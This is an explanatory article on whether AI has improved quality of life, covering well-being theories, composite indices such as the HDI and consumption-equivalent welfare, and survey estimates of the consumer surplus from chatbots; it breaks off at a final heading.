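# Whether AI has improved quality of life, and how that can be measured

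## What it would mean for AI to have improved quality of life

Quality of life is how well people's lives go overall, including their income, health, safety and how life feels to them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that do work that once needed human judgement, such as spotting tuberculosis on an X-ray, choosing what someone reads next or drafting a letter. Whether AI has made life better depends partly on what has happened and partly on how it is measured, and most specialists in well-being have so far declined to say whether it has.

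In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of academics who study well-being, voted on the statement that advances in AI since 2000 had, overall, improved human well-being. *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025) presents 26 answers and the members' reasons. Seventeen members neither agreed nor disagreed, five disagreed, and four agreed, one of them completely.

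The reasons are more useful than the count, because people with similar views gave different answers. David Blanchflower, an economist at Dartmouth, stayed neutral because there was little evidence either way. Arthur Grimes of Victoria University of Wellington was also neutral, but because he thought AI's effects on how people feel about their lives had so far been trivial. Martijn Hendriks of Erasmus University Rotterdam thought, much like Grimes, that benefits and drawbacks roughly cancelled out, but he chose "disagree".

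Members were also answering different questions. Paul Frijters of the London School of Economics, who disagreed, started from a decline in well-being since 2010, which bears on whether life is better than before. Daniel Benjamin of the University of Southern California, who agreed completely, addressed what AI had caused, arguing that it had raised productivity and that higher output generally improves lives. Jan Delhey, a sociologist at Magdeburg, addressed who benefits, and thought the gains were real but concentrated among knowledge workers. These views are compatible, since well-being could have fallen for other reasons while AI improved life, mainly for knowledge workers.

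### Better than before, and better than without AI

A trend is a difference between two dates in the same world. An effect of AI is a difference between two worlds at the same date: the actual one, and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI. The two differences can have opposite signs. Suppose the people of some country rate their lives from 0 to 10, with these invented averages:

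| | With AI (what happened) | Without AI (the counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Change | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Life ratings in this country fell by 0.4 points to 6.6, but without AI they would have fallen to 6.4, so AI raised them by 0.2 points. Something else, perhaps housing costs or loneliness, lowered ratings by 0.6 points, and AI offset a third of that loss. If the rating without AI would have been 6.8 instead, the observed fall would still be 0.4 points, but AI would have lowered ratings by 0.2 points.

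Nobody observes the values in the right-hand column, so researchers have to estimate them, for instance by experiment or by comparing places that AI reached at different times. Until they do, the lack of an answer is not evidence of either a gain or a loss, because a gain of 0.2 points would be just as hard to detect as a loss of 0.2. Chris Barrington-Leigh of McGill University, who voted "disagree", instead suspected that if the answer is unknown, the negatives may well dominate.

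The counterfactual must also specify what people would have used or done without AI. Without chatbots, students would still have had search engines, and investors would have put their money into something else. AI's effect is its advantage over these alternatives, which is usually smaller than the benefit a user notices. Gigi Foster, an economist at UNSW in Sydney, reasoned this way about apps that help people keep to a diet or an exercise routine. Foster accepted that the apps could improve health somewhat, but argued that people who rely on them pass up a chance to build their own determination.

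Average quality of life can rise even when most people become worse off. If AI raises quality of life by 0.5 points for one person in five and lowers it by 0.1 for everyone else, the average goes up by 0.02. Kelsey O'Connor, who researches the economics of well-being, expected AI to help some populations and harm others, and its effects to differ across the parts of a single person's life. People who don't use AI can also be worse off. Delhey suspected that people who do not work with AI tools fear being left behind, and some of the harm falls on workers who label data for low pay or on communities that live beside mines and data centres. According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, some countries are much better placed than others to get higher productivity, more work or improved public services out of the AI they can reach, and poor electricity supply, patchy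 connectivity and a shortage of skills hold many countries back.

### Three accounts of a good life

Even with both columns of the table filled in, someone has to decide what the numbers should measure. Benjamin looked to economic output. Grimes, Foster and Frijters gave much more weight to human relationships or social standing, and Frijters thought consumer convenience "rather unimportant for overall wellbeing". *Measuring Subjective Well-being for Public Policy* (Dolan, Layard and Metcalfe, 2011), a paper for Britain's statistics office, distinguishes three accounts of well-being, each with its own kind of measure. These accounts correspond closely to the standard division in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out with the main objections.

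On the preference account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Economists came to favour it because pleasure is private and hard to compare, whereas choices can be observed and valued in money. The matching measures are income and what people will pay for things. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a well-known objection using the example of a free and always available drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, with severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. Taking it would satisfy one more desire every day, but hardly anyone would call that a better life. Defenders reply that desires about the shape of one's whole life should take priority, or that only the desires of a well-informed person should count. Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken the link with observed choices that made the account attractive. The same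 difficulty arises with AI. Hendriks described social media feeds that use AI to maximise engagement, often with addictive content. Mariano Rojas, an economist in Mexico, doubted that people's choices serve their well-being when a product gathers almost full information about them and its maker wants profit.

On objective-list accounts, some things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge, friendship and freedom from persecution. Measures include life expectancy, literacy and crime rates, or a composite index, which weights several indicators and combines them into one number. Critics ask who draws up the list and sets the weights, and they find it élitist to tell people that something they neither want nor enjoy is good for them. A hybrid version answers part of this criticism by counting the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

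On the remaining account, a life is good if it feels good to the person living it, or if that person judges it to be good. Researchers measure this subjective well-being by asking people how satisfied they are or how they feel. Dolan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of report: ratings of life as a whole, feelings over a short period, such as worry yesterday, and how worthwhile people find their activities. These reports let people decide for themselves how their lives are going, but putting a number on an inner state introduces errors. The classic objection to this account is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or achieving world peace, without their knowing that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter, can answer that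 the intuition against the machine may be unreliable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one case. The objection has less force against life satisfaction, which is more a judgment about one's life than a feeling, but it still applies because a person can be satisfied on the basis of false beliefs.

An example from Rojas shows how the accounts can lead to different conclusions. A lonely person starts using a companion chatbot. They chose it and perhaps pay for it, so on the preference account they have gained. They may feel less lonely in the evenings, which is a gain in experience, but rate their life no higher. If friendship counts as an objective good, they still lack it and may have stopped looking for it. Rojas called such a product a palliative that takes advantage of a deeper social problem.

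Dolan and colleagues cite a real example of this divergence, an analysis of a large British household survey in which the three accounts gave very different pictures for parents, long-distance commuters and graduates. Research on AI also leans positive or negative depending on which good is studied. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI and well-being and classed 44% as positive overall and 46% as negative. Studies of income and health were mostly positive (55% and 51%). Studies of inequality and social cohesion were mostly negative (57% and 51%), and so were 48% of those on employment. These percentages show how many studies reached each verdict, not how large the effects were, and 54% of the studies were conceptual, with no data of their own. Very few dealt with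 subjective well-being. Those leaned slightly positive, which Luna Carmeno and colleagues attribute to the number of trials of tools designed to make people feel better.

### Which AI, and since when

The panel's statement did not define "AI", and members' answers depended on what they took it to mean. Conal Smith, a well-being consultant in New Zealand, took it to mean large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and knew of no strong evidence about them. Smith added that including the algorithms that run social media would make the answer more pessimistic, because the evidence of harm to young people's mental health is fairly robust.

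Most members used the broad sense of AI, which includes machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules) from long before chatbots. This sense adds both large harms and large benefits to the assessment. Francesco Sarracino, an economist at Luxembourg's statistical office, attributed to AI the discovery that controversial posts hold people's attention, and blamed it for the hate speech and false news that spread as a result. Stephanié Rossouw of Auckland University of Technology credited AI with a benefit in medicine, where software from the company Qure.ai reads chest X-rays and CT scans. She quoted a figure of over a million people screened for tuberculosis in 24 African countries. Screening is a step towards better health, but to measure the benefit we would need to know how many people lived longer because of it. A narrow definition that covers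 only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) would exclude both examples.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, as CTV News notes, so chatbots were in wide use for only the last 27 months of the quarter-century that the panel was judging. The panel was therefore mainly judging feeds, search engines and scan-reading software, and its vote provides little evidence about generative AI, which is what most people now mean by AI.

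### Users, and what GDP counts

Most of the growth in chatbot use has come since then. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI keynote figures recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion in late September 2026. In early December, the company said more than 100 million of these users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg.

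Microsoft estimates a broader measure, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used any generative AI product in a given period. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 18.8% worldwide and 33.0% in the United States, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share was 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, a gap of 12.6 percentage points, up from 12.1 a quarter earlier based on figures in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. The worldwide estimate is probably low. About 5.3 billion people are of working age, so 18.8% is roughly one billion people, fewer than OpenAI reports for its own products, although OpenAI's count is a little later and has no age limits. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that the measure covers only selected websites and apps,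 excludes AI features inside other software, and relies on limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China.

User numbers show how many people AI could have affected. They are weaker evidence that AI benefited its users, since some people adopt a tool only because their competitors have. Rojas called this a rat race, in which everyone has to adopt the technology to avoid falling behind.

The usual next measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians add up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports. A household that pays $20 a month for a chatbot adds $240 a year to consumer spending, but if the supplier is abroad, the same $240 is subtracted as an import. A new data centre counts as investment, but the value of any imported chips is subtracted. A law firm's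 chatbot subscription is an input to its other work, so it raises GDP only if the firm then produces more.

Dolan and colleagues explain that governments often treat GDP as a stand-in for well-being because, all else equal, a higher income lets people satisfy more of their preferences. This is partly justified, since GDP in Britain has risen along with life expectancy, but pollution and obesity have risen too. GDP does not measure life expectancy, safety or how income is distributed, and it counts some spending that results from harm, such as when a family buys identity protection after an AI-written scam.

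The largest gap in consumer spending as a measure of chatbots' benefits is free use. According to OpenAI's figures, about eleven in twelve users pay nothing, so what they get from the service adds nothing directly to consumer spending. Spending can even fall when people benefit. If a student replaces a paid tutor with a free chatbot and saves the money, measured consumption falls by the tutor's full fee, however much the student learns.

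## Combining income, health and peace in one measure

Any measure broader than GDP has to combine things measured in different units, such as dollars, years of life and murders per 100,000 people. To build a composite index, designers choose the indicators, put them on a common scale, weight them and combine them with a formula. Designers who make different choices can reach different conclusions from the same data about whether a country has improved.

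### The Human Development Index

The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) created in 1990. It covers health, education and income. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the statisticians first turn each indicator into a score that normally lies between 0 and 1:

score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

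For life expectancy the minimum is 20 years and the maximum 85. Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023, so its health score was 40.8/65, or 0.628. Its education score, 0.396, averages a score for the schooling adults have had and a score for the schooling children can expect. The income score uses the logarithm of national income per person, between limits of $100 and $75,000, because an extra $1,000 does more for poor people than for rich ones. Benin's $3,806 gave a score of 0.550. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which means multiplying them and taking the cube root:

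HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

Before 2010, UNDP used an ordinary average, which gives a country that scores 0.9 on health and income but only 0.3 on education the same score as one that scores 0.7 on all three. The geometric mean, which replaced it, gives the first country 0.62 and the second 0.70. A gain in one area can still make up for a loss in another, but the gain has to be larger if the area with the loss was already weak.

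This formula implies a trade-off between income and life expectancy. If education is unchanged, the HDI stays the same as long as the product of the health and income scores does. For small changes, one more year of life expectancy therefore offsets a proportional loss of income of about ln(income/100) / (life expectancy − 20). The table applies the full formula to Benin and two richer countries, using data from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

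| | Life expectancy | Income per person | Income loss that cancels out one extra year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benin | 60.8 | $3,806 | $317 (8.3%) |
| Costa Rica | 80.8 | $23,417 | $1,979 (8.5%) |
| Kuwait | 80.4 | $56,612 | $5,553 (9.8%) |

In dollars, a year of life counts for about 17 times as much in Kuwait as in Benin. The economist Martin Ravallion objected to this in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). A possible reply is that a year counts for a similar percentage of income in both countries, and that people who are short of food will give up less money for a longer life. But these percentages follow from UNDP's formula and its limits, not from asking people what they would give up. If the minimum life expectancy were 40 years instead of 20, an extra year in Benin would cancel out a 15% loss of income, although the three scores would still have equal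 weights.

The HDI would also miss some of the effects AI might have. Income above $75,000 per person adds nothing to the score, so further growth would not by itself raise the HDI of the nine countries above that limit in 2023, which included Denmark, Ireland, Singapore and Switzerland. Below the limit, the HDI uses the logarithm of income, so a 10% rise in Costa Rica's income would lift its score only from 0.833 to about 0.838. Education is measured in years of schooling, so the score would not change if an AI tutor helped children learn twice as much in the same number of years.

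The standard HDI also does not reflect inequality within a country. UNDP publishes a second version that lowers each score to account for that inequality, which cuts Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. This version still cannot show whether the people with the lowest incomes also have the shortest lives, because data on income and lifespan usually come from different sources.

### Welfare measured in consumption

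In *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2016), the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow imagine a person who is about to live a life in some country without knowing whose life it will be, so it could be rich or poor, long or short. A country's consumption-equivalent welfare is the factor, λ, by which they would have to multiply all consumption in the United States to make this person indifferent between a life there and a life in that country. If λ is 0.92 for France, life in France is as good as life in the United States with 8% less consumption.

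In its simpler version the formula is:

ln λ = u × (e − e_US)/e_US + ln(c/c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²)

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, and c is consumption per person. The life expectancy term multiplies the percentage difference in life expectancy by u. Jones and Klenow use consumption instead of income because money that a country invests does not improve anyone's life until later. Because the formula uses the logarithm of consumption, a 10% rise is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one.

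The function v gives the value of leisure, ℓ, which is time not spent working. A country therefore scores higher if it produces the same amount in fewer hours, but leisure counts the same whether a worker chooses a shorter week or loses a job. If AI put people out of work, their lost consumption would lower the score, but the hours they no longer worked would count as a benefit.

The last term subtracts a penalty for inequality, where σ is the spread of (log) consumption across people. An even chance of consuming $20,000 or $80,000 a year averages $50,000, but with logarithmic utility the imagined person would value it the same as a guaranteed $40,000. This is because a dollar matters more to people who have fewer of them, so the measure doesn't need to assume a separate dislike of inequality.

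In 2005, France's GDP per person was 67% of the American level. Jones and Klenow used household surveys to work out what each difference between the countries was worth, including how evenly people shared leisure as well as consumption. Applying their adjustments one after another gives:

| | France as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| GDP per person | 67 |
| …counting only what people consume | 58 |
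| …and adding longer lives | 67 |
| …and more leisure | 73 |
| …and less unequal consumption | 81 |
| …and less unequal leisure | 92 |

France's GDP per person is a third lower than that of the United States, but the gap shrinks to 8% on a combined measure of welfare. People in France live almost three years longer, which raises France's relative score by as much as switching from GDP to consumption lowers it.

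The same method can put a value on small health gains. In Jones and Klenow's calibration, a year of life in the United States is worth about five years' consumption. American life expectancy was about 78 years, so an AI tool that added five weeks, or a tenth of a year, would lengthen the average life by about 0.13%. Five times that is about 0.6%, so the tool would be worth as much as a permanent 0.6% rise in everyone's consumption.

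*Population and Welfare*, a later paper by Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), supports this figure. It starts from a $7.4 million value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. Spread over the 40 more years that a middle-aged American can expect to live, that is $185,000 a year, or 4.87 times the 2006 consumption of $38,000 per person. With that multiple, a tenth of a year is again worth 0.6%. The paper also tests values of a life half and one and a half times as large, which would put the answer between 0.3% and 0.9%.

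The multiple is lower in poorer countries. In Ethiopia it is just under 2, which makes a tenth of a year worth about 0.3% of consumption. Adhami and colleagues extrapolate this number from the American figure rather than from Ethiopians' own choices, because good estimates of how people value their lives are scarce outside rich countries. They use an assumed formula for how the value of life rises with consumption. A full year of life is then worth about 6% of consumption in the United States and 3% in Ethiopia. Both are below the 8% to 10% of income that the HDI implies, so judging a medical technology by the HDI would give more weight to its health gains.

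Jones and Klenow compare welfare per person, while Adhami and colleagues also count the number of people. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30%. If each extra life adds to welfare, Mexico moves from the 36th percentile of countries by growth to the 88th, and Japan drops to the 32nd. Adhami and colleagues take no side on whether a larger population is better, which philosophers have long disputed.

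### Three ways to bring in peace

Neither measure has a term for peace. The simplest way to include it is through deaths, because war and murder shorten life expectancy, which both measures already count. Suppose that murders rose by 20 a year for every 100,000 people, at every age, in a country where people live to 80 on average. This would add a 1.6% lifetime chance of being murdered, and each victim would lose about 40 years on average, so life expectancy would fall by roughly 0.6 years. At American values, this is equivalent to losing about 4% of consumption. The method needs no separate weight for peace, but it leaves out injury, displacement and the fear that keeps people indoors at night even if they are never harmed.

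A separate peace score can cover more of this. The Global Peace Index, for example, rates countries from 1 to 5 on 23 indicators and weights the indicators according to experts' judgement. Adding such a score to a composite index means deciding how much peace matters relative to income and health. It also means counting some deaths twice, once in the peace score and once in life expectancy.

The remaining option is to estimate what insecurity costs and subtract it from income. The costs include guards, alarms, hospital treatment, lost work and what people would pay to stop being afraid. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes how fear keeps people from moving around and doing business, and how the rich buy private protection where public security is weak, which deepens inequality. An estimate in dollars makes insecurity comparable with income,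 but it is easy to get wrong. Work lost to violence has already lowered measured income, so subtracting it would count it twice. Low security spending can also mean either that a place is safe or that its people cannot afford protection.

A hypothetical region shows how much depends on these decisions. Its income per person rises by 10%, from $20,000 to $22,000, while life expectancy stays at 75. Violence increases, and its peace score falls from 0.80 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table uses the HDI's scales for income and health and combines the three scores in a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results.

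| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income score | 0.800 | 0.815 |
| Health score | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| Peace score | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| Index with 60% on income, 20% on health and 20% on peace | 0.809 | 0.814 |

With equal weights, the region's combined score falls slightly, but with enough extra weight on income it rises. The result changes when income's weight is about 1.4 times that of peace. Collecting more data on the region would not settle which weights to use, because both rows use the same facts.

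Counting peace only through deaths would give yet another result, a clear gain with no loss of peace, because life expectancy has not changed. Better medicine may have saved as many years of life as the violence took. Under the cost method, the result depends on how much of their new income residents would give up to have the old level of safety back, which researchers can ask them. If the answer is more than $2,000 out of $22,000, or about 9%, the region is worse off.

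### Where weights come from

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divides weighting methods into those that rely on patterns in the data and those that rely on a value judgement. Principal component analysis, a data-driven method, gives large weights to indicators that tend to rise and fall together, which helps to condense a long list. But these weights don't depend on how much each indicator matters to people, so something as important as freedom from torture can get a small weight if it doesn't move with the other indicators.

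Equal weights are the easiest of the openly normative methods to explain. The expert group calls them essentially arbitrary, using the HDI as its example. Panels of experts or citizens can choose the weights instead, which makes the value judgements explicit, but the results depend on how the organisers word the questions and whom they invite.

A third option is to infer the weights from people's preferences. Jones and Klenow do this for years of life, using a value of life based on studies of the extra pay that workers require for riskier jobs. Researchers can also ask people directly, or weight income, health and safety by how strongly each is estimated to predict life satisfaction. This approach is the most likely to reflect what people care about, but it is also the hardest to carry out, and any errors in people's choices or survey answers carry over into the weights. For the invented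 region, the weights would at least be based on some evidence of residents' preferences instead of an analyst's own.

### The United Nations' unfinished headline number

The UN Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, at the request of member states, to propose indicators that complement GDP. The group cited AI as one reason to look beyond GDP. It said AI could bring much faster productivity growth along with mass unemployment and new weapons, so judging it by its contribution to GDP alone would be short-sighted.

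Its answer was a dashboard of 31 indicators, shown side by side without being combined. Close to half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The peace indicators include deaths from conflict, and the security indicators include murders and the share of people who feel safe walking alone near home after dark. Others cover healthy life expectancy, disposable income, loneliness and life satisfaction. A government could use the dashboard to see that incomes were rising while safety was getting worse, as in the invented region, but not to decide whether people were better off overall. The group acknowledges this weakness.

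The group recommended developing a few headline numbers but could not agree on any, so it described two candidates. The first would adjust household income per person up or down according to how equally a country shares it relative to a fixed reference level. The second would reduce this adjusted income when health, the environment or another aspect of life fell short of a benchmark, such as the median country. If the second adjustment could only reduce the score, health gains in a country already above the benchmark would not show up. The group noted that, for most aspects other than health, no one has yet estimated weights that reflect people's preferences.

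Marc Fleurbaey, who advised the group, wants dashboards and single indicators to be used together. In *On dashboards and indicators* (2026), he argues that the single indicator should determine what goes into the dashboard, which would require the designers to agree on a theory of well-being first. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) prefer measures that count how many deprivations each person suffers, such as poor nutrition, no schooling and no electricity. These measures show when the same person suffers several hardships at once, which the inequality-adjusted HDI misses. Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing Beyond GDP*, propose an index of living standards and a headline measure of national sustainable development.

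Governments also disagree. Some want no headline number, some want a few and others want a single composite index, according to a United Nations (2026) timeline. In November 2026 Spain and Malaysia, which lead the talks, set out a plan for negotiating a General Assembly resolution. Even an agreed index would be slow to show any effects of AI. The expert group reports that data for several indicators arrive two to four years late on average, so much of the information for 2026 may not be available until 2028 or later.

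### Using an index to follow AI

Growth in the HDI slowed during the period in which AI spread fastest. The global index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) reports that this was the slowest progress outside the pandemic years, and that UNDP named conflict, food insecurity and an unstable climate as obstacles to recovery. The slowdown alone does not show what effect AI had.

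One recent paper does try to follow AI's effects on welfare with an index. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes a Gini-adjusted GDP measure and applies it to the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2010 to 2026. The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. For each country and year, the measure is:

(1 − G) × GDP per person / consumer price index

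Kandasamy divides the result by its value in 2010, so a figure above 1 is meant to show that people are better off than they were then. In all seven countries GDP grew more than the adjusted measure, and the gap widened after 2022. The gap was largest in the United States, which also invested heavily in AI. In Japan and Italy the measure hardly rose, although they invested little in AI. Kandasamy says the timing does not show that AI caused the gap to widen.

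The index also has a flaw that would produce much of this pattern even without AI. The GDP figures are in constant 2015 dollars, so they are already adjusted for inflation, and dividing by consumer prices adjusts for it again. Kandasamy replies that the two adjustments differ because GDP prices reflect what a country produces, while consumer prices reflect what its households buy. That would justify correcting for the difference between the two price indices, but the formula divides by the whole rise in consumer prices. In a country with 3% annual inflation and no change in real income or inequality, the measure would fall from 1 to 0.74 in ten years.

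Inflation also affects the measure more than inequality, which the index was designed to capture. The American Gini coefficient rose from 40.0 to 41.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, which lowers the measure by 3%. Consumer prices rose by 24.6% between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by about 20%. The gap widened after 2022, as one would expect from the surge in prices around that time. Kandasamy suggests checking the results with GDP that has not already been adjusted for inflation, but has not yet done so.

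Fixing the formula would make the index a better description of living standards, but the index still could not show AI's effect, because it does not estimate what would have happened without AI. The years after 2022 brought chatbots, but also an energy shock, high inflation and the after-effects of the pandemic, and any of these could have changed the index's components.

An index is more useful once other research has estimated AI's effect on each component, because its weights can then be used to compare those effects. Suppose studies found that AI had raised American consumption by 1% and life expectancy by a tenth of a year, but had increased the spread of consumption, σ, from 0.50 to 0.52. On Jones and Klenow's measure, the health gain is equivalent to a 0.6% rise in consumption and the extra inequality to a 1.0% fall, so AI's overall effect is a gain of about 0.6%.

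*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes measuring AI's effect on "flourishing", a condition in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their community and environment. Researchers at Harvard had earlier measured flourishing in individuals by asking about happiness, health, purpose, character, relationships and financial security. The paper proposes tracking physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, using both surveys and records of behaviour and living conditions. Its "Return on Flourishing" is the improvement that an AI system causes, relative to its costs, its risks and what the money could have achieved if spent elsewhere.

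Ruan and colleagues also want a rule to prevent large gains in one area from hiding serious losses in another. A company that used AI to raise its staff's pay while wrecking their relationships could not report a success just because the average had gone up. The HDI's geometric mean discourages such trades, whereas this rule would forbid some of them. Someone would still have to make a value judgement about how large a loss is unacceptable. A rule against any loss would exclude almost every technology, while a rule against only catastrophic losses would rarely apply. In the invented region, the fall in the peace score from 0.80 to 0.78 could be judged acceptable or unacceptable. Ruan and colleagues leave such limits to democratic decision. They acknowledge that their weights have no empirical basis yet and that no field trial has tested the framework.

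## Putting a money value on what GDP misses

An index can compare AI's effects only after someone has measured them, and much of what people get from AI has no price. Photography is an earlier example. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from 50 cents to nothing (Brynjolfsson, 2025). GDP includes very little of this growth because people mostly share photos instead of selling them. The switch to phone cameras even lowered GDP, as annual sales of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023.

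Products that people do pay for are also hard to measure, because their quality improves. When a dress costs more than last year's, statisticians have to decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much is better cloth. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) describes a study in which two MIT researchers used AI to read nearly a century of Sears mail-order catalogues. Measured with existing price indices, Americans' consumption of goods grew about tenfold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 39-fold after the researchers adjusted for quality.

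Economists call the missing benefit consumer surplus, the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot gets a surplus of $10 if it costs $20, and $30 if it is free. Brynjolfsson and co-authors have proposed GDP-B (B for benefits), a companion to GDP that estimates this surplus for new and free goods.

### Paying people to give up AI

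In *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 American users whether they would accept a sum of money to give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning. Each person saw only one offer, which the survey software picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

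Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they have, so someone who refuses $50 to give up a chatbot has a WTA of more than $50. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains why WTA equals consumer surplus even for paying customers. A subscriber who gives up a chatbot also stops paying for it, so the compensation they ask for covers only the value above the price.

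A single yes or no reveals little about one person, but many answers to random offers show how the share of refusals falls as the money rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fit a curve to them:

share who accept an offer of p dollars = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The median WTA is the offer that half of users would accept, which is e^(−α/β), or $11.48. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals between $0 and $500, or $124.50. The area equals the mean because each dollar adds to the total only for users who value AI at more than the dollars already counted. The 51st dollar, for example, counts only for users who value AI at more than $50. This mean and median imply a β of about 0.41, and the curve then predicts the following refusals.

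| Offer for one month without AI | Users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

To get a national total, Brynjolfsson and colleagues take the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 and a separate estimate that 56% of adults use generative AI, which gives 115 million users:

$124.50 × 115 million × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

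That is about 0.6% of American GDP. It is 12 times the $14.2 billion that AI companies earned from consumers worldwide in 2025, according to an estimate the paper uses, so most of the benefit would go to users.

In July 2025, the same method gave a mean value per user of $98, with 99 million users and a total of $116 billion. Of the $56 billion rise by March 2026, about $31 billion came from a higher value per user, $20 billion from more users, and $5 billion from the combination of the two. The total for July 2026 was $183 billion. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all the growth came from new users.

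The total depends as much on the number of users as on the value assigned to each. Collis, one of the paper's authors, had earlier used the same $98 and a count of 82 million users to estimate $97 billion, $19 billion less than the later figure for July 2025.

### A total that depends on a minority

Half of users would go without AI for a month for less than $11.48, which is less than many subscriptions cost. The mean is $124.50, about 11 times the median, because a minority say they would need far more. Estimating the total value to all users requires the mean, because the total includes that minority's large gains. But about 70% of the mean comes from the part of the curve above $100.

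The result is therefore sensitive to where the curve stops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% refused even $500, and they count nobody's valuation above that amount. They call this conservative, and it probably is for those people. However, when β is less than 1, the area under this kind of curve keeps growing without limit as the cap rises. The highest offer on the list therefore largely determines the total:

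| Highest monthly value counted | Mean WTA | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | about $64 | about $90 billion |
| $500 (used in the study) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

The third row extends the curve beyond any offer that people saw, and real valuations must drop off somewhere, but the survey cannot show where. The curve also seems too high at its top end, since it predicts that 18% of people would refuse $500, and only 12% did. Lowering it there to match would reduce the mean by roughly $8. Only about 270 people saw each of the seven offers, so the 12% who refused $500 were about 33 people. A slight fall in value per user between March and July could easily be chance.

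The growth over the first year is better supported, because it also appears in the median, which extreme answers hardly affect. The median was 52 cents in a small survey in late 2024, $3.39 in July 2025 and $11.48 in March 2026.

Nobody in these surveys received the money or lost access, so people may have given answers they would not act on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the bias is probably similar in each survey, which makes the changes more informative than the levels. This is a fair defence of the growth rate, but the $172 billion total could still be biased. They also argue that the total may be too low. Respondents may have forgotten the AI inside search engines and customer service. People can also postpone some tasks for a month, so the loss from a year without AI could be more than 12 times the loss from a month. However, a year would also give people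 time to find substitutes, which would reduce the loss.

Adding the $172 billion to GDP would count some benefits twice. Nearly half the respondents use AI in their jobs, and those who do value it more. A freelance translator who earns more with a chatbot will ask to be compensated for the earnings lost by giving it up, but those earnings are already part of GDP.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that willingness to accept (WTA) depends on preferences that may have been manipulated or adapted to people's circumstances. Someone who has lost the habit of writing their own letters may demand $200 to go without a chatbot. The survey would record a larger benefit than before, although part of the increase reflects the lost skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they leave out, and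 say that theirs is not a full analysis of welfare.

The comparison with revenue is more robust than the total. Even with a cap of $200, the estimated surplus is about six times what consumers worldwide paid. But the surplus is a sum of private valuations, so it can differ from the value to society as a whole even if every user answered truthfully.

### Using a product and wishing it away

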